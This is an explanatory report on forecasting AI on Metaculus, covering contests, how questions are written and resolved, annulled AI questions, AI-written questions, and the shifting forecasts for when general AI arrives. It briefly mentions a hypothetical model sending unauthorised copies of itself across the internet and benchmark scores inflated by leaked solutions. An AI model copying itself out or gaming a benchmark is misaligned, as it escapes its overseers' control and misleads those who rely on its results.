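People also forecast on AI in contests about the coming year's news. One grew out of the annual predictions that Scott Alexander published on the blog Slate Star Codex and later on Astral Codex Ten (ACX). In ACX's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, Alexander joked that Metaculus now did all the work while the blog got the credit. More than 4,500 people took part in 2025. The prize pool that year was $10,000, up from $2,500, according to Metaculus' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest* (2025).

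Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten suggested all the questions for the 2026 contest, whose subjects included AI, American politics, international affairs and culture. Forecasters predicted whether the United States would adopt an AI safety law or executive order that year, and whether an AI-generated song would become a hit.

In the comments at Astral Codex Ten, one reader asked whether the song question would count music that people had written with some help from AI, and said their forecast would range from 5% to 80% depending on the answer. Another pointed out that the question's page explained this. Other readers complained that too many of the questions were about America, or that the questions were ones any prediction market would have. Readers who choose the questions evidently have biases too, though different ones from an AI safety funder's.

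The hedge fund Bridgewater's 2026 contest with Metaculus had $30,000 in prizes. Bridgewater advertised questions with answers that an investor can use within months, on layoffs at AI companies and on how much Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon would report spending on equipment and buildings.

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, runs a separate annual survey that is easy to confuse with these forecasts. It does so with the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In 2025 the survey's combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. In Forecasting AI Progress, by contrast, people underestimated benchmarks and, if anything, overestimated economic indicators. The survey also drew on different people. AI Digest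 recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media, and many were early in their careers and expected rapid progress, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

### What the money buys

Larger prizes have not always attracted larger crowds:

| | Prize money | Questions | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting AI Progress | $50,000 | 111 | 25 to 100 per question |
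| Labor Automation Tournament | $35,000 | 93 | 25 to 63 per question in December 2026 |
| ACX contest, 2025 | $10,000 | 33 | More than 4,500 in total |
| The question on when the first general AI will arrive | None | 1 | About 1,900 by June 2026 |

In these cases, a popular blog and a famous question attracted far more people than the larger prizes did. Still, nearly every question in the jobs tournament has at least 27 active forecasters, the number for a typical Metaculus question. Even the question about the number of janitors in 2035 has drawn 52 forecasters. Sponsors are most useful for dull questions like this, which may matter to somebody's plans but would otherwise attract little interest.

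Funders who commission questions also pay for preparation. A volunteer writing a question about AI and employment is unlikely to consult 33 people, plan for changes in official statistics and add a second question to allow for a recession. But preparation does not prevent every problem, as the supercomputer questions in Forecasting AI Progress showed, even though that tournament had an expert board and more prize money than any of the later AI projects for human forecasters described here.

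The subjects have followed the partners' interests. Until 2025 most partners worked on the dangers of advanced AI, and many of their questions concerned AI capabilities, chips and the race between developers. Questions about economic effects appeared from the beginning, in Open Philanthropy's first tournament, but were mostly about share prices and other financial indicators. Detailed questions about nurses, teachers and new graduates came only with partners who cared about employment. These questions cover only the United States, and so leave out call centres in India and the Philippines, where AI might affect a much larger share of jobs.

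Some gaps don't depend on who pays, because some important questions can't be scored. *Long list of AI questions*, the list behind the Future of AI series, gives three stars to the most important questions and marks which ones suit a forecasting tournament. A question about the computing power per dollar of Nvidia's best chip in 2025 has three stars and is marked as suitable. A question about the chance that a model trained with ten times the computing power of GPT-4 will send unauthorised copies of itself across the internet also has three stars, but the list marks it as too hard to resolve with reasonable effort.

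The list's suggested remedy is a "resolution council", a panel that would study the evidence and give its best judgment as the answer. A funder could pay for the panel, and Metaculus could then ask about more of the dangers that worry its partners. But forecasters would be predicting the panel's conclusion, and if the panel shared the funder's assumptions, forecasters who also shared them would score better.

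## How an AI question is proposed, edited and opened

Users can propose questions without a sponsor, and volunteer moderators help them make the wording more precise. The wording is hard to change once people have started forecasting, so most of the editing has to happen before the question opens.

### From draft to open question

A question goes through four stages:

| Stage | Who can change the text, besides administrators | Can the public see it? |
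|---|---|---|
| Draft | The author and anyone the author invites | No |
| Pending (waiting for review) | The author, invited users and moderators | No |
| Upcoming | Moderators | Yes |
| Open | Nobody | Yes |

Administrators can edit a question at any stage, but they try not to change its terms once it is open, because people have already made forecasts based on them. If they do change the terms, they usually note it on the page and in the comments. Metaculus warns authors that it treats proposals as suggestions and edits them freely. An author who dislikes the result can ask to stay anonymous.

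The moderators are forecasters elected to the role, according to Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*. They typically approve a suitable question within a week or two. Priority subjects include AI and anything at least ten years away.

Metaculus receives many good proposals but tries to open only as many questions as its forecasters can give proper attention. If it opened them all, the same forecasters would have to divide their time among more questions, and each Community Prediction would be based on fewer forecasts.

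Because administrators' time is limited, moderators reject a question if working out the answer would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes, unless the question is important enough to justify the effort. This rule favours AI questions that can be answered with a published number over those that require someone to study a model's behaviour.

Moderators reject questions that could spread dangerous information, such as how to build a bioweapon. They also usually reject questions that would give a forecaster a reason to do harm. A question about whether someone will steal a leading AI model could break the second rule, though Metaculus makes exceptions when the public interest is clear.

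People with only a rough idea for a question can post it in a discussion thread. Metaculus's former AI team encouraged this in *Discussion topic what are some suggestions for questions to launch*, telling users to be "brief, hand-wavy" but to explain why they cared about the answer. The team then drafted the questions.

### Making a vague question precise

A question passes what Metaculus calls the Clairvoyance Test, which comes from Philip Tetlock, if someone who could see the future could answer it. "Will AI get much better at coding?" fails because "much better" has no fixed meaning, so even someone who knew every program that AI will ever write couldn't answer it. Metaculus gives another example that does poorly on the test: "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?"

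The author first needs a measure. Suppose they choose RepoTest, an imaginary benchmark of 500 real programming tasks. The source could be the maintainers' public leaderboard, which is safer than company announcements because each company may run the test differently.

The author then chooses a threshold. If the best system today solves 62% of the tasks, 65% is too easy to be interesting, and 100% may be impossible because a few of the tasks are faulty. The author settles on 90%, with the start of 2028 as the deadline. A system released in late December might not appear on the leaderboard until January, so the author must also specify in the criteria whether the release date or the leaderboard date counts.

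The source could change as well. The maintainers might replace some tasks or close the leaderboard. If the author gives no instructions, administrators look for an equivalent source, accept small changes of method, and after a large change try to use the old method or a similar source. They can annul the question if nothing suitable exists. An author who wants something else has to write it down. The finished question might read:

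> **Will an AI system solve at least 90% of RepoTest before January 1, 2028?**
>
> This question resolves Yes if the RepoTest leaderboard lists a score of at least 90% with a test date before January 1, 2028. The system must have had no human help and only one attempt at each task. Otherwise, the question resolves No. If the maintainers change more than 50 tasks, only scores on the original 500 tasks count. If the leaderboard closes, administrators will use results for the same tasks from another credible source, or annul the question if there are none.

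Metaculus defines "before" a date as before the first moment of that date in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), unless the question's author names another time zone. "Before 2028" and "before January 1, 2028" therefore mean the same thing. Metaculus discourages "by", which leaves it unclear whether the date itself is included.

A "credible source" can be a published article by journalists or academics, or public information from an authority with specific knowledge of the subject or responsibility for it. Other information qualifies if most of the evidence suggests it is correct. None of these counts if there is significant controversy about whether the information is correct. Unsourced claims on blogs, social media and personal websites generally don't count. An AI company's report on its own model could qualify, but probably not if other researchers seriously dispute it.

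Moderators also work through a checklist. Metaculus wants absolute dates, because a reader ten years from now may not know when "the next 100 years" began. Prices in long-range questions should normally be adjusted for inflation. A question should not depend on somebody saying particular words, as "Will OpenAI say it has built general AI?" would, because people under pressure tend to choose vague ones.

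A formal document is a better test. In early 2026, Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file an S-1, the registration form for selling shares to the American public, before 15 March. Even then, the criteria need to cover confidential drafts, which companies can submit first.

The checklist also says that the title should make the same claim as the criteria. An early Metaculus question asked whether a robot or AI would injure a human being "in the coming months" or allow one to come to harm "through inaction". Read literally, the second part could cover any accident that a nearby robot or AI failed to prevent. It resolved No, so whoever resolved the question evidently read it more narrowly.

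*Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls a question misaligned when its literal wording departs from its intent, which can happen even when the wording is precise. For example, an AI system could score above 90% on RepoTest because its training data included the solutions, and the question would resolve Yes without AI having become much better at coding. *Best practices for question writing* lists "spurious resolutions" and "trivial pathways" among the common failures of technical questions.

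Metaculus recommends asking several specific questions when a single question can't capture the subject. For coding, the author could add questions about the number of programming jobs or the share of a company's code that AI writes. A training-data leak would then distort only one answer. Chevalier complained that precise questions tend to be too narrow to be useful, which is why Metaculus began combining them into indexes.

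### A path to both Yes and No

A Yes-or-No question also needs a practical way to reach either answer. Metaculus once asked, "Will any prediction market cause users to lose at least $1M before 2023?" The loss could come from hacking, a scam or a market that paid out on the wrong result. A clear news report would have settled the question as Yes. But journalists seldom cover prediction markets, so a lack of reports did not prove that no such loss had occurred. Administrators would have had to investigate every market to justify a No, and they threw the question out instead.

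Forecasters have a reason to exaggerate an event's probability if they notice that the question can only resolve Yes or go unscored. Someone who believes the chance is 10% gets a Baseline score of −232 if they forecast 10% and the event happens, but almost +100 if they forecast 99.9%. Neither forecast is scored if the event doesn't happen, so forecasting 10% can only lose them points. Metaculus therefore says such a question should be annulled even if the event clearly occurs.

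Questions about AI accidents and security breaches can have the same flaw, because companies may keep such incidents quiet. One remedy is to ask whether credible sources will report an incident before the deadline, and to state that the question otherwise resolves No. Forecasters must then estimate both the chance of an incident and the chance that it becomes public. The RepoTest question avoids this problem because anyone can check the leaderboard on the last day.

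### Choosing the form

The author could instead ask when an AI system will first reach 90% on RepoTest, or write a group of questions with the deadlines 2028, 2029 and 2030. A date question gives one score. In a group, forecasters get feedback from the earliest question while the others are still open, but each question is scored separately. If a system reaches 90% in 2027, all three resolve Yes, and forecasters are rewarded or punished three times for being right or wrong about one event.

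On a date question, the author must also decide whether to leave the upper end of the range open. Suppose someone thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening before 2030, a 40% chance before 2040, and a 60% chance of happening after that or never. If the range has an open end at 2040, their median is "after 2040". If the end is closed, they must put all of their probability before 2040. Keeping the same proportions would then move their median to the start of 2030.

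Open ends are therefore the safer choice for AI milestones. Metaculus' *When will an AI solve half the questions on a Miklós Schweitzer* (2023), about a Hungarian mathematics competition, has an open end at the start of 2040. In January 2025, the Community Prediction put 8.8% of its probability beyond that date. The figure was 2.4% for a Metaculus (2024) question with an open end in January 2034, about when an AI would be among the site's best forecasters. Neither figure distinguishes a milestone reached a year after the range ends from one that is never reached. A wider range would help a little, but Metaculus advises against making ranges wider than necessary.

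Multiple choice suits a set of scenarios of which exactly one must come true. Metaculus's standard example is "Which AI world will come to pass before 2050?" It closely resembles Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), which uses scenarios discussed by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. By mid-2025, 230 people had forecast:

| Scenario | What happens, roughly | Community Prediction |
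|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Progress stalls | 11.8% |
| Futurama | AI changes society much as earlier technologies did, mostly for the better | 27.1% |
| AI-Dystopia | Similar technology makes life worse | 24.7% |
| Singularia | AI far beyond human ability creates a utopia | 20% |
| Paperclipalypse | AI of that kind destroys humanity | 16.5% |

People in 2049 may disagree about whether they live in Futurama or AI-Dystopia, even though the options look mutually exclusive. Under Paperclipalypse, nobody would be left to receive a score, so a forecaster who cared only about points would give it the lowest probability allowed and divide the rest among the other four options.

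For "if A, then how likely is B?", an author can create a conditional pair from two existing Yes-or-No questions. Suppose A is a law restricting AI and B is a score of 90% on RepoTest. Readers may want to know whether the law would slow AI down, but the two forecasts can mislead them. Imagine that fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that fast progress makes politicians more likely to act:

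| | Chance that the law passes | Chance of 90% with the law | Chance of 90% without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Slow progress | 20% | 20% | 30% |

The law lowers the chance of reaching 90% by ten percentage points in both cases. Yet the correct forecasts are 65% if the law passes and 50% if it doesn't, because a law is a sign that progress has been fast. Chevalier called finding conditions without this kind of confounding "the challenge". He suggested asking forecasters directly for the effect of a policy, but acknowledged that such questions might be impossible to score.

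### Questions written by language models

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used language models for the whole process of generating and resolving forecasting questions. The work comes from the forecasting company FutureSearch, and two co-authors, Dan Schwarz and Lawrence Phillips, used to work at Metaculus.

The process began with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. For each text, an AI agent with web access proposed between one and seven rough questions, and another agent added precise criteria. Without web access, the models had produced a question about whether a space mission would launch by the end of 2025, when the launch had already been postponed to 2026. Other agents then rated all 14,073 drafts. To be kept, a draft needed the top mark for quality, for clarity and for how easily an AI agent could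 resolve it. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, about one in nine of the drafts.

All the questions were about events between October and December 2025. In January 2026, three copies of an agent based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer. The copies disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent based on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 gave a further opinion on those.

An expert forecaster checked 100 of the questions by hand, taking 13 minutes on average, and found three that should have been annulled. Allowing for the small sample, Bosse and colleagues estimated an annulment rate of 3.9%, compared with about 8% for Metaculus, though their 95% interval (1.1% to 8.4%) includes the Metaculus figure. Their questions also allowed only three months for problems to arise, whereas many on Metaculus stay open for years. In a separate test, experts judged 8.1% of 149 questions too flawed to resolve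 properly and another 16.8% trivial or uninteresting.

The automatic resolver made four mistakes on the 100 questions, for an estimated error rate of 4.9%. Two were wrong answers, and two were questions it should have annulled. It annulled only five of the full 1,499 questions; at the expert's rate, it would have annulled about 45.

The agents struggled with long documents and with databases that require filling in a search form. They also had trouble establishing that something obscure had not happened. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The Gemini agents treated a lack of search results as evidence and got the answer wrong.

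Bosse and colleagues sorted the questions into twelve topics, none of which was AI. Most of the questions were about regulation, politics, economics, the courts and international conflict. The results are encouraging for short questions about the news, but they don't show whether a language model can define an AI milestone in terms that will still make sense in 2040.

Metaculus automates the questions for MiniBench, a series of two-week bot contests, each with about 60 questions and $1,000 in prizes. In late 2025, software generated the questions from public data such as stock prices, economic statistics and Google search trends, according to Metaculus' *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting*, which also announced plans to include questions written by language models. By spring 2026, Metaculus described the creation and resolution of the questions as fully automated and expected the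 results to be "slightly noisier". Metaculus acknowledges in *MiniBench* that the questions are of lower quality and less diverse. Its own experienced writers still write and select the questions for its main bot tournaments.

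## How open questions are clarified, repaired and resolved

Even a careful author can't foresee everything that may happen while a question is open. When something goes wrong, administrators follow the default rules in Metaculus' *FAQ*, unless the question's own criteria contain different instructions:

| Problem | Default rule |
|---|---|
| The criteria are unclear | Clarify them if this is fair to people who have already forecast |
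| The source has closed, or is out of date or wrong | Find an equivalent source, or annul the question |
| The source makes a minor change to its method | Accept the new figures |
| The source makes a major change to its method | Use figures from the old method or a similar source, or annul the question if there are none |
| Nobody can establish what happened | Resolve as Ambiguous |
| The facts are clear, but the question doesn't fit them | Annul |
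| Administrators resolved the question wrongly | Resolve it again, if appropriate |

Forecasters can report a problem with a question by tagging the administrators in a comment. If nobody mentions the problem while the question is open, Metaculus requires stronger evidence for a complaint made after it closes.

### Clarifying the criteria

The imaginary RepoTest question allows an AI system only one attempt at each programming task. Suppose a company's system writes 100 solutions to each task, tests them itself and submits the best. Forecasters would disagree about whether that counts as one attempt or 100. If an administrator then decides which count is right, everyone who read the criteria the other way will have been forecasting on a different question.

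Metaculus is more willing to clarify a new question than an old one, because forecasters cannot change the forecasts they had in place before the clarification. On a question that runs for a year, less than 1% of the scored time has passed by the third day, so anyone who misread the criteria can still revise their forecast. After 300 days, more than 80% has passed. Metaculus may also clarify a question when its criteria contradict each other, or when it can fill a gap without changing the meaning much. If no clarification would be fair, the question often ends unscored.

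Administrators use the resolution criteria to settle such disputes. The background text on a question's page seldom helps, and the criteria take precedence wherever the two conflict.

Sometimes the event a question asks about has already happened when the question opens. A question about a nuclear detonation in a Japanese city by 2030 clearly means a new detonation, not those of 1945. But when Metaculus asked whether Facebook would introduce a feature explaining its news feed recommendations, the question's author didn't know that the feature already existed, and the question resolved as Ambiguous. The same can easily happen with AI benchmarks, where a record score may appear in a little-read paper weeks before anyone adds it to a leaderboard.

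### When a source closes or changes

Some questions are about what one organisation publishes, such as the official count of electoral votes. In others, the source is only a convenient approximation of the truth. If the criteria don't make clear which kind a question is, Metaculus treats the source as replaceable. An author can prevent that by writing that the question tracks one publication, even if that publication contains errors.

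Replacing a question's source can change its answer. Metaculus gives the example of the world's homicide rate in 2021, for which two credible estimates were 5.8 and 5.0 per 100,000 people. If a question asked whether the rate was above 5.5, the answer would depend on which estimate administrators used.

Small changes to an AI benchmark can also affect how a question resolves. Suppose a system solves 447 of RepoTest's 500 tasks, or 89.4%, and the maintainers then remove five faulty tasks that no system had solved. The score becomes 447 out of 495, or 90.3%, which passes the 90% threshold. Metaculus would probably consider this a minor change and accept the new figure. If the maintainers replaced half the tasks, administrators would need results on the original set, which companies may have stopped running.

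Even a short question may have to be annulled if data are missing. An expert checked 100 machine-written questions for Bosse and colleagues and found three that needed annulment, all because of missing data. For one, a US government shutdown had halted collection of the figures. For the other two, the permitted sources didn't publish what the question required.

A much larger loss for AI forecasting came in July 2025, when Meta closed Papers with Code, a website that tracked the best published results on AI benchmarks. *Papers with Code* (2026), published by the would-be successor site Codesota, counts 9,327 leaderboards that disappeared. The old address now leads to a list of trending papers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

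Metaculus has no special rule for questions that relied on Papers with Code, so its usual rule on closed sources applies. According to Coursera's *Papers With Code*, the site's data is still public, so administrators can use it to check records set before the site closed. For later dates, they need another leaderboard. One candidate is a revival that a Hugging Face employee announced as nielz_r in *Reviving Papers with Code*. But a new leaderboard may accept different results, so administrators would have to decide whether it is equivalent to the old one.

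The closure does not affect questions that already had an answer. One benchmark example is Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, a group of questions about the record score on a broad knowledge test on several dates. For one date, the median forecast was 86.6% and the answer was 86.4%.

A test can also fall out of use while its leaderboard stays online. If companies abandon RepoTest for a harder benchmark, no new scores will appear, and the question will resolve No even if every new model could pass. The source still works and the criteria are clear, so none of the rules for repairing a question applies.

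### Ambiguous and Annulled

One question that Metaculus resolved as Ambiguous was whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv before the end of 2022. Some troops clearly entered in February, probably more than 100, but administrators found no clear evidence of the number. They couldn't leave the question open to see whether more troops would come, because it could then resolve only as Yes or Ambiguous, which would have rewarded forecasters for overstating the probability of Yes.

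Metaculus gives "When will a fusion reactor reach ignition?" as an example of a question to annul, because its criteria didn't define ignition. Researchers use the word differently depending on the type of fusion and on which energy inputs and outputs they count.

Metaculus introduced the Annulled resolution in April 2023. Before then it recorded both kinds of failure, including the fusion question, as Ambiguous, so older data don't show which kind was more common. The distinction between the two resolutions is still unclear. When Microsoft dropped the price of ransomware kits from an annual report and administrators found no substitute, a question about the price resolved as Ambiguous, although the rule on closed sources mentions annulment.

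### Reversing a resolution

Metaculus can change a resolution that was wrong given the information available at the time. Some questions also include rules for changing the resolution later. For example, an election question might resolve on the first reports, so that forecasters get their scores quickly, and resolve again if the final count differs.

The general rule is hard to apply when an AI benchmark's solutions have leaked. Suppose the RepoTest question resolves Yes, and a year later researchers discover that the winning system had been trained on the solutions. The resolution was reasonable given the evidence administrators had, so the rule doesn't clearly support reversing it. A question author who wants protection against leaks has to write it into the criteria.

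### Why administrators can't always move the closing date

Metaculus allows retroactive closing, which removes the zero scores that follow an early event, only when the timing does not affect the outcome. Metaculus once broke this rule by approving a question about when the number of working satellites would exceed 5,000, with a clause that closed the question retroactively on the launch date of the 5,001st. Because the outcome was itself a date, the clause gave forecasters a reason to exaggerate the chance of an early date.

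The same objection applies to every question about when AI will reach a milestone. It may also apply where timing seems irrelevant, as in a question about whether a company's next model will score 90% on RepoTest. The company might hold the model back until it scores well, so the release date and the result would be connected.

### AI questions that needed a ruling

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft announced that Altman and Greg Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. *When will Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's "advanced AI research team" release* (RyanBeck, 2023) asked when the team would release its first model or its first addition to an existing model. The question opened on 21 November and was due to close in June 2026. Altman returned to OpenAI within days, and administrators annulled the question on 29 November.

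The question arguably still had a literal answer, since a team that never formed would release nothing by June 2026. But most forecasters had presumably assumed that the team would exist and were estimating how fast it would work. Annulment protected them but gave no credit to anyone who had foreseen Altman's return.

Metaculus' *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery* (2025) affected many more people. It asked whether US residents would be able to order Starbucks delivery through one of several major AI interfaces before 2026. The question was part of that year's ACX contest, and about 1,300 people forecast on it. The Community Prediction was 75%. Administrators annulled the question on 30 January, twenty days after it opened and two days before the planned spot scoring time.

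AI agents that operate a web browser may have made the wording outdated, because they can in principle order from almost any shop. OpenAI had released one, Operator, a week before the annulment. One person following the contest, who called this their favourite question of the year, was disappointed and concluded that the hardest part of forecasting is writing a question with all the necessary exceptions.

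The third annulled question was *When will an AI program be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts?* (2021), which was due to stay open until the end of 2299. Since 2021, Metaculus has replaced its main score and retired the Metaculus Prediction, so any criteria that relied on either would have become hard to apply. When the question was annulled, 185 people had made forecasts, and Metaculus showed a median of August 2032.

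The median forecast date now looks late. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, including those in the Metaculus Cup. If that would have met the question's criteria, the median was about six years too late, but the error won't be scored because the question was annulled. Annulments may make Metaculus's record on AI look better than it is if they tend to remove questions whose outcomes surprised everyone.

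Administrators also have to interpret questions that do get an answer. qumeric asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the informatics olympiad, and the question resolved to 3 February 2025. The olympiad isn't held in February, so administrators can't have based the date on a medal won at a live contest. They probably relied on a result OpenAI published that month, in which its o3 model scored above the gold threshold on the 2024 problems. A stricter reading would have kept the question open until an AI system took part in the contest itself.

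### Resolution Councils

Metaculus uses Resolution Councils for questions that it thinks could be among the top 1% on the site for impact. A council is a person or group, named in advance in the question's criteria, with the authority to resolve the question. Members choose the answer that best fits the question and its criteria. If a member is unavailable, Metaculus may appoint a replacement.

Councils reduce the number of Ambiguous resolutions, and they suit AI questions that can't be resolved with a published number. Parallel Forecast, a forecasting group, once announced a council of volunteer AI researchers that any forecasting project could consult. But *Types of specification problems in forecasting* warns of the burden on forecasters when an arbiter's decision is hard to predict. That burden grows on long-range questions, because people forecasting today can't know who will sit on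 the council in 2050.

AI systems may eventually take over routine resolutions. Metaculus (2023) asked by what year they would resolve its binary questions. The answer for 2025 was No, and forecasters later gave a 70% chance that it would happen by 2030. Work by Bosse and colleagues suggests that annulment will be a weak point. Their three Gemini agents would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions, because they tended to rely on search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. The Opus agent that reviewed their disagreements made all five annulments.

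### The text or the intent

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract and follows a reasonable reading of the text whenever it can. Forecasters agreed to be scored on that text. If administrators could resolve a question by what its author meant instead, forecasters would have to guess the author's intent, and two careful readers might forecast different things.

Readers who want to know about the world but see only a question's title may learn the probability of something much narrower than they had in mind. Alexander complains that prediction markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria".

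The essay *Systematizing Epistemics* argues for giving principles more weight. Question writers can set detailed rules in advance, as in American accounting, or state broad principles and settle the details when they arise, as in international accounting. The essay gives the example of a question about whether the US Senate will pass a particular gun bill. That question is easy to resolve, but the answer could be No even if the Senate passed the same measures in another bill. A question about any bill "such as" that one would be closer to what readers care about but harder to judge.

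The author proposed a compromise in which the question writer's intent settles ambiguous wording but can't override clear wording. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices* gives an example where this would help. A question resolves Yes if a reputable journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than people do. An article then finds that the software is better in a few fields and worse in most. The criteria don't cover this, but the question's writer presumably meant better overall, so the question would resolve No.

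A commenter on *Systematizing Epistemics* argued that the harm from uncertainty about how a question will resolve outweighs the benefit of a better answer. The commenter also pointed out that people disagree about which wording is clear, and doubted that a flexible approach could work outside a small group of like-minded forecasters. This is a serious problem for Metaculus, where more than a thousand strangers may forecast on one question. Resolving questions by their written criteria is safer there, provided that anyone who quotes the forecast reads those criteria first.

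A question about mathematics now provides a hard test of both approaches. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) concerns a set of famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The Community Prediction was 38% some time before OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. According to the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), OpenAI's paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced the solution together. Whether that counts as "solved by AI" depends on how much human help the phrase allows, and forecasters may have made different assumptions about this.

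A later question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), has stricter wording and also requires publication in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. A proof produced jointly by humans and AI would not count, which makes the question easier to resolve. But its median, which at one point was December 2035, would have misled someone who wanted to know when AI would help to solve such a problem.

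## The questions that ask when general AI will arrive

When people quote a Metaculus date for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), it usually comes from one of two questions. Few readers would guess the criteria from the titles. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a user called Anthony, presumably the founder Anthony Aguirre, set four conditions that a typical college-educated person could easily meet. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has harder conditions, which only some people could meet. Neither question had resolved as of the latest figures, which date from between July and October 2026.

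### The weak question

Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the weak question's text under its original title. One AI system must meet all four conditions:

| Condition | What the system must do | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Claimed for GPT-4.5 |
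| Winograd schemas | Score at least 90% on a robust set of these language puzzles | Probably met |
| SAT mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of this American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages | Met |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Learn this Atari game from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | No known demonstration by a general model |

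The Loebner Prize was a contest for chatbots, and its silver medal was for a program that judges couldn't tell from a person in a text conversation. A Winograd schema tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "The lamp didn't fit in the box because it was too tall", for example, "it" means the lamp.

The system must also be "unified". It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for instance, or describe what it sees while it plays the game. Anthony added this rule to exclude a bundle of separate programs, each built for one task.

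A public demonstration would resolve the question, and so would a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system can do all this. If people dispute the claim, Anthony and two AI experts of Anthony's choice decide by majority vote. The question closes on 1 January 2200, and Anthony will almost certainly not be available to judge a dispute that late.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, counted the first three conditions as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He said GPT-4.5 had met the Turing test condition, GPT-3 the Winograd condition and GPT-4 the SAT condition. But these are three different models, and GPT-3 scored well below 90% on Winogrande, the question's example of a Winograd schema set. A newer, much stronger model could probably meet both the Winograd and SAT conditions.

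The Turing test is harder to settle. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) called it the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one. The judges look for weaknesses, and they could ask for something that a commercial model's safety training makes it refuse. The contest is also no longer held, and a separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), resolved as Ambiguous in March 2025. The weak question avoids this problem because it only requires a test "of the type" that would win the medal.

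The remaining requirement is a video game from 1984. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* says the question was answered in spirit in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 and Agent57, a program that plays Atari games, both showed surprising generality. It also reports that OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours when playing video games.

Models have improved a great deal since then. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and 99.9% when the software preserved the model's reasoning between requests. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). A model this good at unfamiliar games might well be able to explore Montezuma's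 Revenge. But companies have little commercial reason to spend 100 hours of play on an old game, so the weak question's date may now depend mostly on whether somebody runs the test.

Claims that AGI already exists don't resolve the question. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there." AGI Society pointed out that neither named a definition or a test. Brockman speaks for a developer, but to resolve the question he would have to say that one system meets its four conditions.

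### The strict question

Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves most of the strict question's criteria as they stood in March 2026. There are again four conditions for a single system:

| Condition | What the system must do | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a two-hour test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions designed to unmask it | No known test that meets the terms |
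| Robotics | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people | No known demonstration |
| Knowledge | Average at least 90% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions from many academic subjects | Met |
| Programming | Solve at least 90% of the problems in APPS, a set of coding tasks, with one attempt at each | Not known, because developers have moved to other tests |

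GPT-4o fell just short of the knowledge threshold at 88.7%, and later models have passed it. GPT-4 scored 22% on the APPS coding tasks. Most of the best models since then have no published APPS score, because developers prefer harder and more realistic coding tests. Some of these models might reach the required 90%, unless APPS contains too many faulty problems for any model to do so.

The Turing test and robotics conditions each require only one successful demonstration. Metaculus administrators judge whether the Turing test was well designed. The robotics condition will probably take longest to meet, since it requires hardware and fine manual control as well as intelligence.

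Metaculus has loosened both questions. The weak question used to require that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams, which outsiders could hardly check for a model trained on much of the internet. The 2026 text drops this limit. The strict question used to require at least 75% on every MMLU subject as well as the 90% average. These changes make the conditions easier to verify, but the old and new medians are forecasts of slightly different events.

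### How the dates have moved

The table shows the medians at different times, with the quartiles in brackets where they are available.

| Date of forecast | Weak question | Strict question |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2050 | About 2070 |
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| Early 2025 | 11 December 2026 (September 2025 – October 2029) | 4 April 2030 (October 2026 – April 2038) |
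| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 (December 2025 – May 2030) | – |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 – June 2045) |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 (November 2026 – March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 – June 2041) |
| July–October 2026 | 3 September 2027 (September 2026 – November 2029) | 8 November 2030 (March 2028 – October 2036) |

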